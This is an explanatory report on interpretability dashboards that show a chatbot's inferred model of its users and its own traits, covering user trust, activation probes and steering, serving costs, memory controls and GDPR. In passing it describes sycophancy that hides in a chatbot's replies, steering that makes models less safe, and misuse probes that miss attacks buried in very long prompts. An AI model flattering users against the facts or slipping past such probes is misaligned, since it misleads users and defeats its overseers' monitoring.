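Participants also rated the statement "I trust the information provided by the system" from 1 to 7, once after using the plain chat and once after using the full dashboard. Chen and colleagues don't say in the text of their paper that this rating changed significantly. The only difference between the interfaces that they call significant there is in participants' willingness to use them, and they base their conclusions about trust on the interviews. The statement is also ambiguous, because with the dashboard "the system" provides readings as well as advice. Someone who believed the readings but no longer believed the advice could reasonably have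 given almost any rating.

Chen and colleagues conclude that users "calibrated trust based on the accuracy of the user model". In other words, people trusted the chatbot more when it was right about them, not necessarily when its advice was right.

### When a correct guess is a reason to trust the advice

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks for a week's itinerary on an island. The panel correctly shows "older adult", and the chatbot tells her that the ferry runs every day in winter. The ferry timetable doesn't depend on her age. If the chatbot gets timetables wrong one time in five for users of every age, it is just as likely to be wrong here whether or not the panel is right about her. Seeing the correct label shouldn't change how much she trusts what the chatbot says about the ferry.

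Her age does matter for other parts of the itinerary. If the chatbot suggested suitable walks 90 percent of the time when it had her age right and 60 percent of the time when it was wrong, a correct reading would be a good reason to trust the walks. In general, a reading is evidence about a piece of advice only to the extent that the advice is better when the reading is right. Accurate readings plausibly improve advice on much of what TalkTuner's participants asked about, such as outfits and exercise plans, so the ten who tied their trust to the readings had some reason to. Accurate readings are much less likely to improve answers about prices, opening hours or drug interactions.

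Users can immediately check a chatbot's guess about their age, but they have to leave the chat to check a ferry timetable it gives them. They may mistake a correct guess about themselves for evidence that the timetable is right too. Some correct guesses are also unimpressive, because nearly all of TalkTuner's participants were college-educated adults, and guessing that about any one of them would usually be right.

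A correct reading can also be a reason for more caution. Some models perform worse for users described as having less education, so a person correctly shown on the dashboard as having "some schooling" should check the chatbot's facts more carefully. It would be a mistake for that person to trust the chatbot more because the dashboard is right about them.

Wrong readings are often more useful, but only for judging the advice they affect. If the panel accurately shows the chatbot's model of him, a man who sees "female" has a reason to distrust the chatbot's outfit suggestions, but no new reason to doubt its answers about the weather.

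### A controlled trial with the system model

The best controlled evidence on calibration comes from displays of the system model, meaning the chatbot's own disposition. In a 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues had 246 people talk to Llama 3.1 8B and judge how strongly it showed empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

To display these traits, the team first found a direction in the activations for each one. For empathy, another language model wrote five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair told the chatbot to be compassionate and the other told it to be detached. The same model also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job. Llama answered every question under every instruction, giving 400 answers, and a third model helped the team discard those that didn't show the intended trait. The team then averaged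 the activations over the compassionate answers and subtracted the average over the detached ones to get the trait vector, v.

When a user sends a message, the system takes the activations at its last token, a, and computes a projection score:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

As in a probe, a · v is a weighted sum of the activations, and ‖v‖² is the same sum with v in place of a. If v were (2, 1) and a were (3, −1), a · v would be 6 − 1 = 5 and ‖v‖² would be 4 + 1 = 5, so the score would be 5/5 = 1. A score of 1 means the activations extend one length of v in the direction of empathy, and a negative score means they point the other way. The system can compute the score before the chatbot starts its reply, so the display is a forecast of how the chatbot will behave.

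The team rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme values from simulated conversations, and gave each end of the scale its own label. For example, an empathy score of −0.3 appeared as 30 percent "unempathetic" and 0 percent "empathetic".

Everyone in the trial had two ten-minute conversations, in varying order. In one, the chatbot had instructions to be a helpful assistant, and in the other, to be bold and willing to role-play. Nobody saw any scores during the first conversation. For the second, the team randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group of 81 saw only definitions of the traits. Another 85 people saw a static chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions. The remaining 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, with a graph of how a trait had changed over the conversation and an alert for the trait that had just changed most.

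People rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each conversation, on scales from −10 to 10. To calculate each person's error, the researchers rescaled the ratings to match the chatbot's scores, squared the difference for each trait, averaged the six squares and took the square root. Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight, so someone who was off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1 on the sixth would have an error of about 0.45, although their average miss would be 0.33. The main result compares people's post-conversation ratings to the chatbot's average scores over the whole conversation.

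People did badly without a display. In the first session, their errors were around 0.6 to 0.7, and their ratings after ten minutes of conversation were less accurate than their predictions beforehand. In the second session, people who saw either chart had a lower average error than the control group, by 0.36 times the typical spread among individuals (d = −0.36). If errors followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60 percent of the time. Most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge.

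The updating chart did better than the static one (d = −0.32), but this result is less certain. It was only moderately significant (p = 0.037), and the updating chart had no significant advantage when the researchers compared people's ratings with the chatbot's first or last scores. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their hypotheses, which they recommend doing in future replications.

Participants in the trial also rated how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. Between the start and end of the study, these ratings rose by 0.41 points out of 7 in the control group, but did not rise among people who saw a chart. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts made people more aware of the limits of their understanding, while those without one grew more confident without becoming more accurate. This is plausible, but it rests on a barely significant rise within the control group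 (p = 0.046), which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups.

### The earlier static display

Karny and colleagues had used a static chart and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B in their 2025 study, where people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before seeing any scores, people predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait. On average, they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than its scores indicated.

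After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for those who hadn't (p = 0.042, d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but it may have had little effect. People assigned to see it already trusted the chatbot somewhat more before it appeared. That earlier gap wasn't significant, but the published test result implies a d of about 0.29, nearly two-thirds the size of the later gap. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the study.

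Even if the chart raised trust, that wasn't clearly an improvement, because people who saw it felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. In the 2026 trial, by contrast, trust rose by 0.27 points in the control group but not among people who saw a chart. The two studies don't show that displaying the chatbot's traits reliably raises or lowers trust.

One participant in the 2025 study did seem to get a useful warning. They had asked for truth and honesty, but the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing these, and the chatbot then presented false information. Luck may have played a part, because the score for hallucination (making things up) was the least reliable of the eight. When the team tested it on instructions written to produce different levels of the trait, the intended level explained only 34 percent of the variation in the score, compared with 73 to 90 percent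 for traits such as empathy and toxicity.

### Whether people learned about the chatbot or the panel

The 2026 trial compared people's ratings with the same measure of activations that the charts displayed. If the charts had shown random numbers and the researchers had scored everyone against those numbers, people who had seen the charts would still have done better than people who hadn't. The same would happen if a company doctored its display to make its chatbot look less sycophantic, a danger Karny and colleagues raise themselves. A smaller error is therefore evidence of better understanding only if the scores measure behaviour well and people did more than copy them.

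Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, so they had to combine information from many turns and couldn't read off an answer. Their results give this some support. If people with the updating chart had copied the last reading they saw, they should have done better than the static group when the researchers used the final scores, but they did not do significantly better. People could also have roughly averaged several readings, though, which the graph makes easier. That takes attention but no understanding of the chatbot.

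People may also have learned how to use the scale. In the 2025 study, people's predictions rose and fell with the actual scores for every trait, so they had some idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot. They mostly misjudged how high or low the scores would be, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse rating scale may have made those errors look larger. If a chart shows that a friendly chatbot scores 0.3 for empathy, someone who would have guessed 0.8 can reduce their error just by choosing smaller numbers.

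It is also uncertain how well the scores measure behaviour. In the 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues checked them using instructions that asked for different levels of each trait, from 1 to 10. The requested level explained at least 90 percent of the variation in the scores for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of these instructions and came within about one point of the intended level on average. These checks show that the scores respond to instructions, but not that a person reading the chatbot's replies in an ordinary conversation would agree with the scores.

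The score's formula also fails to subtract a neutral starting point. Suppose a single activation averaged −3 for compassionate answers and −5 for detached ones. The trait vector would be 2, and a typical compassionate answer would score (−3 × 2) / 2² = −1.5, which the chart would label "unempathetic". The team's later rescaling wouldn't fix this, because it leaves negative scores negative. Their check against the requested levels wouldn't detect it either, since scores can rise steadily with empathy and still have zero in the wrong place. This may not have happened with the real scores, but people gave their ratings on a scale where zero was the midpoint between two opposites, so a misplaced zero would count against them.

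Karny and colleagues describe four participants in detail. They chose some people with large errors and some with small ones, so the cases don't show how common each reaction was. In the table, positive numbers mean the chatbot was empathetic or sycophantic, and negative numbers mean the opposite.

| Chart | How the person judged the chatbot | Trait | Chatbot's score | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
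| Static | Disagreed with the chart after reading the replies | Empathy | −0.51 on average over nine turns | −0.7 |
| Static | Used the chart as a guide | Sycophancy | −0.74 or lower on 10 of 13 turns | +0.5 |
| Updating | Watched how the chart changed with each question | Empathy | −0.46 on average | −0.4 |
| Updating | Set the chart aside and relied on the replies | Empathy | −0.38 on average | +1.0 |

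The person in the last row had asked the chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. They found it "very kind and empathetic" and said they could tell from its replies whether it was honest or toxic. Karny and colleagues present this as a failure to use the display, but they agree that the replies seemed supportive "on the surface", so the display itself could just as well have failed.

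They argue that the score is preferable because activations can show a disposition that the text conceals. This makes sense for sycophancy, because a chatbot could agree with a user at the expense of the facts without making that obvious. It is less convincing for empathy, because most people would call a chatbot kind if its replies were always kind, whatever its activations indicated.

The first row is better evidence for the scores. The static chart showed the chatbot as very slightly empathetic, but this person found it "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The chatbot's empathy score had turned sharply negative after they changed the subject to retirement savings, though they couldn't see that. Their reading of the text therefore agreed with the activations rather than with the chart on the screen. The person in the second row instead relied on a chart that never changed, and their final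 ratings hardly differed from their predictions before the conversation. People can evidently misplace their trust in a display as well as in the chatbot.

### Why the result may not carry over to the user model

Karny and colleagues' charts showed the same traits that people had to judge. A TalkTuner reading such as "older adult" describes the chatbot's model of the user, not its behaviour. To use the reading, people also need to know how the chatbot treats older adults, which the panel doesn't show. They can get some idea by pinning another age and comparing the answers, but a single comparison can mislead.

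People also know their own age without a dashboard, so an equivalent trial for TalkTuner would have to ask them what the chatbot has inferred about them and score their answers against the probe's output. Someone could get a perfect score and still not know whether the chatbot's answer to a factual question is correct, such as whether the ferry runs in winter.

An updating display may also be less useful for attributes such as a user's age and education, which don't change during a conversation. In the 2026 trial, the charts helped most with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more between messages. TalkTuner's readings do change, as participants noticed, but some of that change is error, and people watching it could learn more about the probe than about the chatbot.

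A dashboard's readings of users can also provoke feelings that have little to do with the quality of the advice. The woman who got better answers as "male" said she was "a little offended" at not being understood. An accurate guess could just as easily flatter another user. A chart that describes the chatbot as robotic is less likely to provoke such feelings.

Unlike the displays in the Karny studies, TalkTuner lets people change what it shows. Being able to correct a reading raised its users' trust. Some of that trust was probably deserved, because pinning changes the advice. But a person who has just corrected their age may feel that they have corrected the whole answer, including facts that the control can't improve.

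### Explanations and over-reliance

The 2026 trial measured what people believed about the chatbot, but didn't test whether they acted on good advice and rejected bad advice. Research on explanations suggests that a display might not help much with that. Huang and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, say that explaining an AI system's decisions can affect how people experience, trust and understand it. But it often makes little difference to how well people perform a task, how well their trust matches the system's reliability, or how much they over-rely on it, which means trusting its answers whether or not they are right. In one study they cite, citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random, though trust dropped when people checked them.

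Karny and colleagues cite similar findings that explanations can raise trust even when they don't reflect how the system reached its answer. They also cite evidence that when a chatbot shows its reasoning step by step, people's trust depends mainly on whether they agree with the conclusion, and less on whether the reasoning is good. The ten TalkTuner participants who tied their trust to the user model may likewise have become more willing to believe the chatbot because they agreed with what the panel showed about them.

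According to Huang and colleagues, over-reliance can fall when an interface includes a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Explanations work particularly well when people ask for them or when the system has just done something unexpected, so a panel that is always on the screen is not ideal. TalkTuner's controls are more promising, because a user who finds an answer odd can change an attribute and see whether the answer changes too. A dashboard could add a forcing function by asking users to guess how the chatbot has classified them before showing them the reading. It could also ask them which parts of an answer they would expect to differ for someone else.

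Huang and colleagues also say that ordinary users generally prefer information about how confident a model is, and that showing the probabilities a model gives to its own words could help people match their confidence to the model's. TalkTuner's percentages describe the chatbot's guess about the user, though they look like information about its confidence in an answer. A traveller who sees "older adult, 95 percent" beside a ferry timetable could easily think the timetable is almost certainly right. One remedy would be to mark the parts of an answer that change when the user pins a different age. The suggested walks might then be marked, but the ferry times, which should be the same for everyone, would not be, and the traveller would still need to check them with the ferry company.

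## Technical requirements for a commercial chatbot

TalkTuner served its 19 study participants from a single graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia A100. A commercial chatbot answers many people at once, and its provider often replaces the underlying model. To offer the same panel, it would have to meet several requirements, though fewer if the panel only displayed readings and didn't also steer the model.

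In the table, "strong" means a company already does this in a product, "moderate" means working software exists, and "weak" means the evidence comes from small or artificial tests.

| Requirement | Display only | Display and steering | Evidence that a provider can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations while serving users | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Read them cheaply | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Keep readings accurate and faithful for real users | Yes | Yes | Weak |
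| Steer each user's answers separately | No | Yes | Moderate |
| Correct answers without damaging them | No | Yes | Weak |
| Repeat the work for every new model | Yes | Yes | Moderate for training, weak for testing |

A panel of sliders with no readings, like the cost slider that Bo and colleagues tested, would not need to meet the third requirement, because it does not show what the chatbot believes.

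### Access to the activations

Only the organization that runs a model can read or change its activations. Users of a closed chatbot can only exchange text with it, so no browser extension could add TalkTuner's panel. Outsiders have to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Karny and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B in their 2026 trial for this reason. The choice was a compromise, because the model had to be fast enough for live conversation and the smaller ones they tried behaved too inconsistently.

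Even a provider that runs the model itself may lack the access to its activations that a dashboard needs. Providers serve models quickly with software called an inference engine, which gains some of its speed by dropping features that researchers rely on. The popular open-source engine vLLM, for example, has no built-in way to read or change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that adds both.

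A company that hosts a model can also sell access to the model's internals. In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let customers adjust features inside Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B without running either model themselves. By April 2025, Goodfire was calling Ember a general-purpose interpretability platform and the Llama service an early application. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* now advertises Silico, a tool for companies that want to understand and debug their own models, with access on request. Labenz puts the price at $1,000 a month in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer. A developer planning a consumer dashboard shouldn't count on Ember's Llama service being available today.

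### The cost of reading

A model computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds only the probes' arithmetic. TalkTuner's twelve reading probes do 12 × 5,120 = 61,440 multiplications in total. Llama 2 Chat 13B does roughly 13 billion multiplications to process one token, about one per parameter. The probes run once per message and add about 1/200,000 of the computation needed for one token.

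Training the probes also takes little compute. Chen and colleagues report about three minutes per probe on their A100. If that figure covers one category at one layer, training all the reading and control probes at all 40 layers would take about two days. A provider that already knew which layers to use would need only a few hours. Accuracy levelled off at 300 to 500 conversations per category, so 3,600 to 6,000 would be enough for all twelve.

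The more noticeable extra computation comes from the sentences TalkTuner adds to get its readings, one for each attribute. The system has to discard these sentences before the chatbot answers. The four sentences total about 40 tokens. If the server has kept its intermediate results for the conversation, it processes only those 40. Otherwise, it has to process the whole conversation again for each attribute, which adds about 12,000 tokens per message for a 3,000-token conversation. The computation also grows with the number of attributes, since 80 attributes would need 80 sentences.

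Karny and colleagues avoid this by scoring the last token of the user's message. They use a single list of activations at that token to score all six of their traits, and could use it to score many more. They say this takes little extra computation.

Probes may be less accurate at the position that takes less compute, because TalkTuner's control probes also use it and were less accurate than the reading probes on the Reddit comments. A provider might recover some of the lost accuracy with better training data. Using this position also avoids the risk that an added sentence prompts the model to guess.

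### Probes already in production

Google runs activation probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best probes made about as few errors as a separate language model checking the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

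This is strong evidence that a large provider can read activations from a current model during normal service at almost no cost. Goodfire also lists a post from October 2025 about using probes in production with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. Spotting an address in a message is a different task from working out who wrote the message, though it sounds closer to a user model.

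Neither deployment shows that probes can read user attributes accurately enough for a dashboard. Users don't see a misuse probe's output, and most conversations contain nothing for it to flag. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold accordingly, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. A dashboard shows every user a reading after every message, so users see its mistakes frequently. Showing "unknown" more often could reduce those mistakes, but it would also give users less information.

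When the Gemini team's probe was unsure, about 8 percent of the time, the system passed the request to a full language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. This works because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of it. A dashboard can't easily use the same method, because it is supposed to show what the chatbot itself has inferred about the user. A second model might be more accurate about whether a user was a woman, but the dashboard would then be showing the second model's inference instead of the chatbot's.

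Their results suggest that any probe may fail on long inputs. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. Much of this is due to averaging, since a few suspicious tokens hardly change the mean of several hundred thousand. TalkTuner reads a single token, so it wouldn't fail in quite this way. But a more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also missed 88 percent of the long attacks when it had trained only on shorter inputs. Training on long inputs reduced that to about 1 percent but took 22 times as much compute. The team reached 3 percent without training on long inputs by having the probe score short stretches of text and keep the highest score.

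### Steering many users at once

Steering also requires little computation. Adding a vector at ten layers takes 51,200 additions per token, and all the vectors for TalkTuner's twelve categories would fit in little more than a megabyte. The difficulty is that a server handles many users at once.

As *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) explains, serving software combines many requests into one pass through the model to make full use of the GPU. With continuous batching, the default in vLLM and several other engines, requests can join or leave the batch after every token. Suppose the first of three people in a batch has pinned "male", the second has pinned nothing and the third has pinned "older adult". At layer 20, the server has to add one vector to the first person's activations and another to the third's, and leave the second's unchanged. One token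 later, the second person's answer may finish and someone who has pinned "high" status may take their place.

The software should add a separate vector for each person in a batch, using a vector of zeros for anyone who has pinned nothing. Someone who pins two attributes still needs only one vector, because the server can add the two together first. If the software could apply only one vector to a whole batch, the server would have to group people by their settings. Counting "not pinned" as an option, TalkTuner's four attributes allow 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 240 combinations, so many batches would be nearly empty.

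A second complication is that engines use CUDA graphs to save time. A GPU normally receives its instructions one small operation at a time, and each launch takes a moment. According to *CoRun* (2026), a CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single launch, but the recorded operations and memory locations have to stay valid. Code that interrupts the model at layer 20 to change its activations doesn't fit the recording. Engines commonly use these graphs while the model writes its answer but not while it reads the prompt, so steering, which happens during writing, is more likely to lose this speedup than a reading taken at the end of the user's message.

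*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured that benefit for a seven-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time. On an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, the graphs made generation 1.26 times as fast, saving about 3 milliseconds per token. A 300-token answer would take about 4.4 seconds without them and 3.5 with them. On the cheaper L4, the gain was only 3 percent. Busy servers handle many requests at once, so a large chatbot's slowdown without the graphs may differ from these figures.

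Ko and colleagues' plug-in deals with both complications by building the reading and steering operations into the recorded graphs and letting an operator set the vector, strength and layers separately for each request. They say this slows the model only a little, but give no figure, and they advise developers to change as few internal states as possible. Very large models have to be split across several GPUs, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to steer these without extra passes through the model. The software now exists, but a provider would still have to measure its speed with thousands of users who had pinned different things.

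Rewriting answers may be the biggest expense. TalkTuner rewrites its answer whenever a user pins an attribute, so someone who tries three settings makes the chatbot write four answers instead of one. A provider could save money by limiting rewrites, but people discovered biases by comparing answers, so the limit would remove one of the panel's main uses.

Steering can still affect a chatbot's answers after a user unpins an attribute such as "male". Servers usually store the intermediate results for earlier parts of a conversation, and those for a steered answer still carry the effect of the added vector. The chatbot will keep using them unless the server recomputes them from the text.

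### Side effects of steering

Steering can change an answer's quality as well as its content. Chen and colleagues published some of TalkTuner's answers in full, and a few have problems that their 30-question tests couldn't detect. In one case, the user asked for three car brands that would suit them. The chatbot named Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi when steered towards high socioeconomic status, but when steered towards low status it named none and suggested that the user think about budget and fuel efficiency. The test only measured which answer suited which group, so an answer could pass without doing what the user had asked.

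In another example, the chatbot was asked to explain supply and demand while steered towards "some schooling". It used toys and sad toymakers, and scattered emoji through the answer. That might suit a child, but the category also includes adults who left school early. The training data could explain this, because the instructions defined "some schooling" as elementary school, middle school or anything else before high school, and many of the invented users were probably children. Pinning a level of education may therefore also change the age the chatbot writes for.

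Side effects generally get worse as steering gets stronger. *AxBench* found this for instruction following, which declined as strength increased. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* reports that steering too strongly can make the text degenerate or lose fluency, and limits this by capping the size of the change and adjusting the strength at each layer.

A more flexible safeguard is to check how far steering has moved the model's choice of the next word. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) compares the probabilities with and without steering, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

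D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next word without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum is over all possible next words. The method tries several steering strengths and uses the highest one that keeps D below a set limit. Suppose that, without steering, the chatbot would write "dress" with probability 0.9 and "suit" with probability 0.1. If steering changed these to 0.8 and 0.2, D would be about 0.04. If it changed them to 0.2 and 0.8, D would be about 1.15.

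A man who pins "male" on the dashboard wants the second change, but a strict limit would prevent it. A loose limit would allow it, but might also allow changes that damage the rest of the answer. The check also takes time, because the system has to repeat part of the computation for each strength it tries.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that a steering vector can work on some inputs but weaken, fail or reverse on others. A user who pinned "older adult" might get suitable exercises but unsuitable travel advice, with no sign of the problem on the panel. Steering can also make a model behave less safely in ways unrelated to the control's label, so a provider would have to repeat its safety tests with the controls on. There are 239 combinations that include at least one pin, so it would probably have to test a sample.

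A provider also couldn't assume that a new attribute would be steerable just because a probe could read it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used activations both to detect hallucinations and to try to correct them, but correction by steering failed in all seven models tested. User attributes seem easier to steer, since TalkTuner's pins did change the answers.

### Upkeep across model releases

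A probe's weights work only for the model it was trained on. After a provider trains a new version, the same direction in the activations may represent something else, and different layers may work best. Karny and colleagues read layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, while TalkTuner steers layers 20 to 29 of its model. *Neural Procedural Memory* steers layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-4B, but layers 46 to 48 of MiniCPM3-4B, a model of about the same size. The plug-in from Ko and colleagues also needs a new settings file for each model, and they note that new models come out every few weeks.

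Retraining the probes takes little work, because the training conversations are plain text and a provider can run them through the new model. Testing takes much longer. A provider would need about 730 people whose real attributes it knew to measure an accuracy of around 78 percent to within three percentage points. Checking whether the panel was equally accurate for women and men would require about that many of each. The provider would also have to recheck that the readings were faithful and that steering worked.

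Those people should be real users, since probes that score well on invented users often do worse on real ones. Google could use real traffic for its misuse probes after removing personal information, because a request for help with a cyberattack is still recognizable without the sender's name. A dashboard's probes need that information as training labels, so a provider would have to find users willing to state their age, gender, education and income, and those users might not be typical.

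Long conversations add to the problem. TalkTuner's model can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, while the long prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000. Even in the short sessions of the TalkTuner study, the panel sometimes stopped reflecting what people had said at the start. A provider could keep the last confident reading on the screen, but the display would change less than the chatbot's internal model does, and so represent it less accurately.

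### Reasoning models and stored memory

Llama 2 Chat starts its answer straight away, but many newer chatbots first write a long passage of reasoning, and TalkTuner's study didn't cover models of this kind. A reading taken at the end of the user's message could be out of date by the time the answer begins, because the model's internal representation of the user may change during the reasoning. The simplest solution would be to take a second reading just before the answer. The reasoning may also contain explicit statements about the user, such as that they are probably a student, which a panel could quote. But such statements aren't always a reliable guide to what shaped the answer.

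Steering is harder to adapt to models that reason before answering. If the system steers only the final answer, the model may already have planned an outfit for a woman by the time the "male" vector takes effect. If it steers the reasoning too, it might alter thousands of tokens before the answer begins, and small side effects would have more time to accumulate. Steering only the first few tokens of the reasoning might work, but a provider would have to test that.

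A chatbot with stored memory can also receive contradictory information about a user. For example, its saved notes might include "the user is a retired teacher" when the user pins "adolescent" to get help choosing a present for a grandson. The note enters the model as text, while the steering pushes the answer toward an adolescent. The answer could follow either one or mix them, for example by suggesting a teenager's present for a retired teacher. In the tests by Bo and colleagues, a sentence about cost rarely made a significant difference to a steered answer, but pages of notes about someone's life would counteract the steering more than a single sentence does.

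The product could avoid the contradiction by looking for notes that conflict with a pin and asking the user what to do about them. Someone correcting a mistake would probably want to change the note as well, whereas the grandparent would want to keep the note and apply the pin to one conversation. TalkTuner's button doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Controls without steering

A provider could also build the controls without steering, by having each click insert a hidden sentence about the user before the next answer. This would add only a few tokens and work with any serving software. It would also need less maintenance, because the same sentence could be reused with a new model. The provider would still have to check how each model responded to it.

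Such a panel would still need accurate and faithful readings, and the hidden sentence could encourage stereotyped advice. The provider could compare this version with steering by giving each to a random group of users and checking which group got better answers. Until someone runs that trial, the hidden sentence is the more practical choice for a first product. Steering requires more engineering and testing, so it would have to produce noticeably better answers to be worthwhile.

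## Privacy law, business incentives and the controls products already offer

A provider that could build the dashboard might not want to, and it isn't obvious that anyone could require it to. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already have settings that let users see or change some of what shapes their answers. According to the companies' 2026 descriptions, none of these settings displays the internal user model.

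| Control | What the user sees | What it consists of | What a correction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A summary or list of remembered facts | Text | What the product adds to later conversations |
| Written instructions | The user's own words | Text | What the chatbot receives along with each message |
| Personality settings | A choice of styles | Settings for the chatbot's manner | Tone, but not abilities or safety rules |
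| Advertising preferences | Past ads and the topics used to choose them | Records outside the chat model | Which ads appear |
| Age estimate | "Under 18" or "18 or older" | The output of a separate classifier | Whether teen protections apply |

### What users can see and change today

ChatGPT builds its memory from past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary of this memory and type corrections, but the summary leaves out some details. A list of sources that contributed to an answer, such as an old chat or an email, may also appear below it. The list doesn't show what the model inferred from those sources, and OpenAI warns that it may not include everything that shaped the answer.

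Claude saves its memories as separate topics that users can edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these exclude health, race, religion, politics and gender identity by default. Users can choose to include them, and Claude then displays a notice whenever it saves a memory about one of them. The default limits what Claude saves, but not what the model infers while answering. If a user mentions chemotherapy, Claude will probably take it into account in its answer even though it doesn't save it to memory.

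As of March 2026, Google offered some paying users in the United States a version of Gemini that drew on their email, photos, searches and YouTube history. They could ask for the same answer again without personalization, which is a little like changing a setting in TalkTuner and comparing the results. But this removed all the personal information at once, so users couldn't tell which fact had changed the answer.

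Written instructions are a simpler control. Free users of ChatGPT can write up to 1,500 characters about themselves or the answers they want, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says these apply to every chat. OpenAI also offers personalities such as "Professional" and "Cynical", and its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. These options record how the user asked the chatbot to behave, but a user who picks "Candid", for example, gets no measurement of whether it has stopped flattering them.

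The age estimate is the most similar to TalkTuner because it is a guess about users that they can see and contest. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses signs such as when someone is active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the topics they discuss. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets extra content restrictions until they prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

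Proving one's age changes the account's category, which isn't the same as changing the chatbot's internal model of the user. A verified 40-year-old who writes like a teenager could still get advice suited to a teenager. Proving one's age also takes far more effort than clicking an arrow on a dashboard, but OpenAI has a reason to require proof, since teenagers would also click the arrow to be treated as adults.

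### Deleting "vegetarian"

Suppose a woman has started eating meat again, but ChatGPT still has a saved memory that she is vegetarian. She asks for a week of dinners and gets lentil curry and tofu. She asks for a side dish for the curry, then notices the outdated memory, deletes it and returns to the same chat to ask about Saturday's dinner.

The deletion stops ChatGPT from using that saved note in future. But the conversation still contains the curry, the tofu and her question about the side dish, and she has added no evidence that she isn't vegetarian. The model processes all of this when it writes its next answer, so its activations probably still indicate that she is vegetarian, and she may well get mushroom risotto on Saturday.

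Starting a new chat may not stop ChatGPT from using old information about a user, because it can also draw on past conversations. To remove something completely, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the information but leaves the source in place, so a user might still get vegetarian recipes without being told why. Similarly, turning off personalization partway through a Gemini chat doesn't stop Gemini from using the earlier messages.

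Her quickest fix is to type "I eat meat now". TalkTuner doesn't show diet, but a dashboard that did would help her notice that she needed to do this. If it still showed "vegetarian, 85 percent" after the deletion, she would know that her edit hadn't corrected the current conversation.

### Whether a passing inference is personal data

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A chatbot's provider can usually identify users through their accounts, so the question is whether activations that encode "probably female" count as information relating to the user.

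There is a good argument that a chatbot's internal guesses about a user count as personal data under the GDPR. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. The court said that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect is linked to them. A guess that changes the advice a user receives has an effect on that user. The GDPR also doesn't require information to exist for any minimum time. In *Bridges* (2019), an English court held that police facial recognition processed passers-by's personal data, even though the system discarded the data almost instantly when it found no match. That ruling doesn't bind EU courts.

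On the other hand, nobody can learn the user's gender from a list of 5,120 numbers without applying a probe, which the provider may never do. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A provider could argue that activations are likewise just a step in working out a response, rather than personal data.

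No EU court seems to have ruled on whether a model's activations are personal data. Regulators have mostly discussed a model's weights, the numbers fixed during training. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings national regulators together, concluded that whether they do depends on the model. Neither view settles the question for activations, which a model computes afresh from one person's messages.

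A user's messages to a chatbot are generally personal data, so the GDPR already applies to what the provider does with them. It is still unclear whether the chatbot's inferences about the user count as separate information that the user can ask to see or correct.

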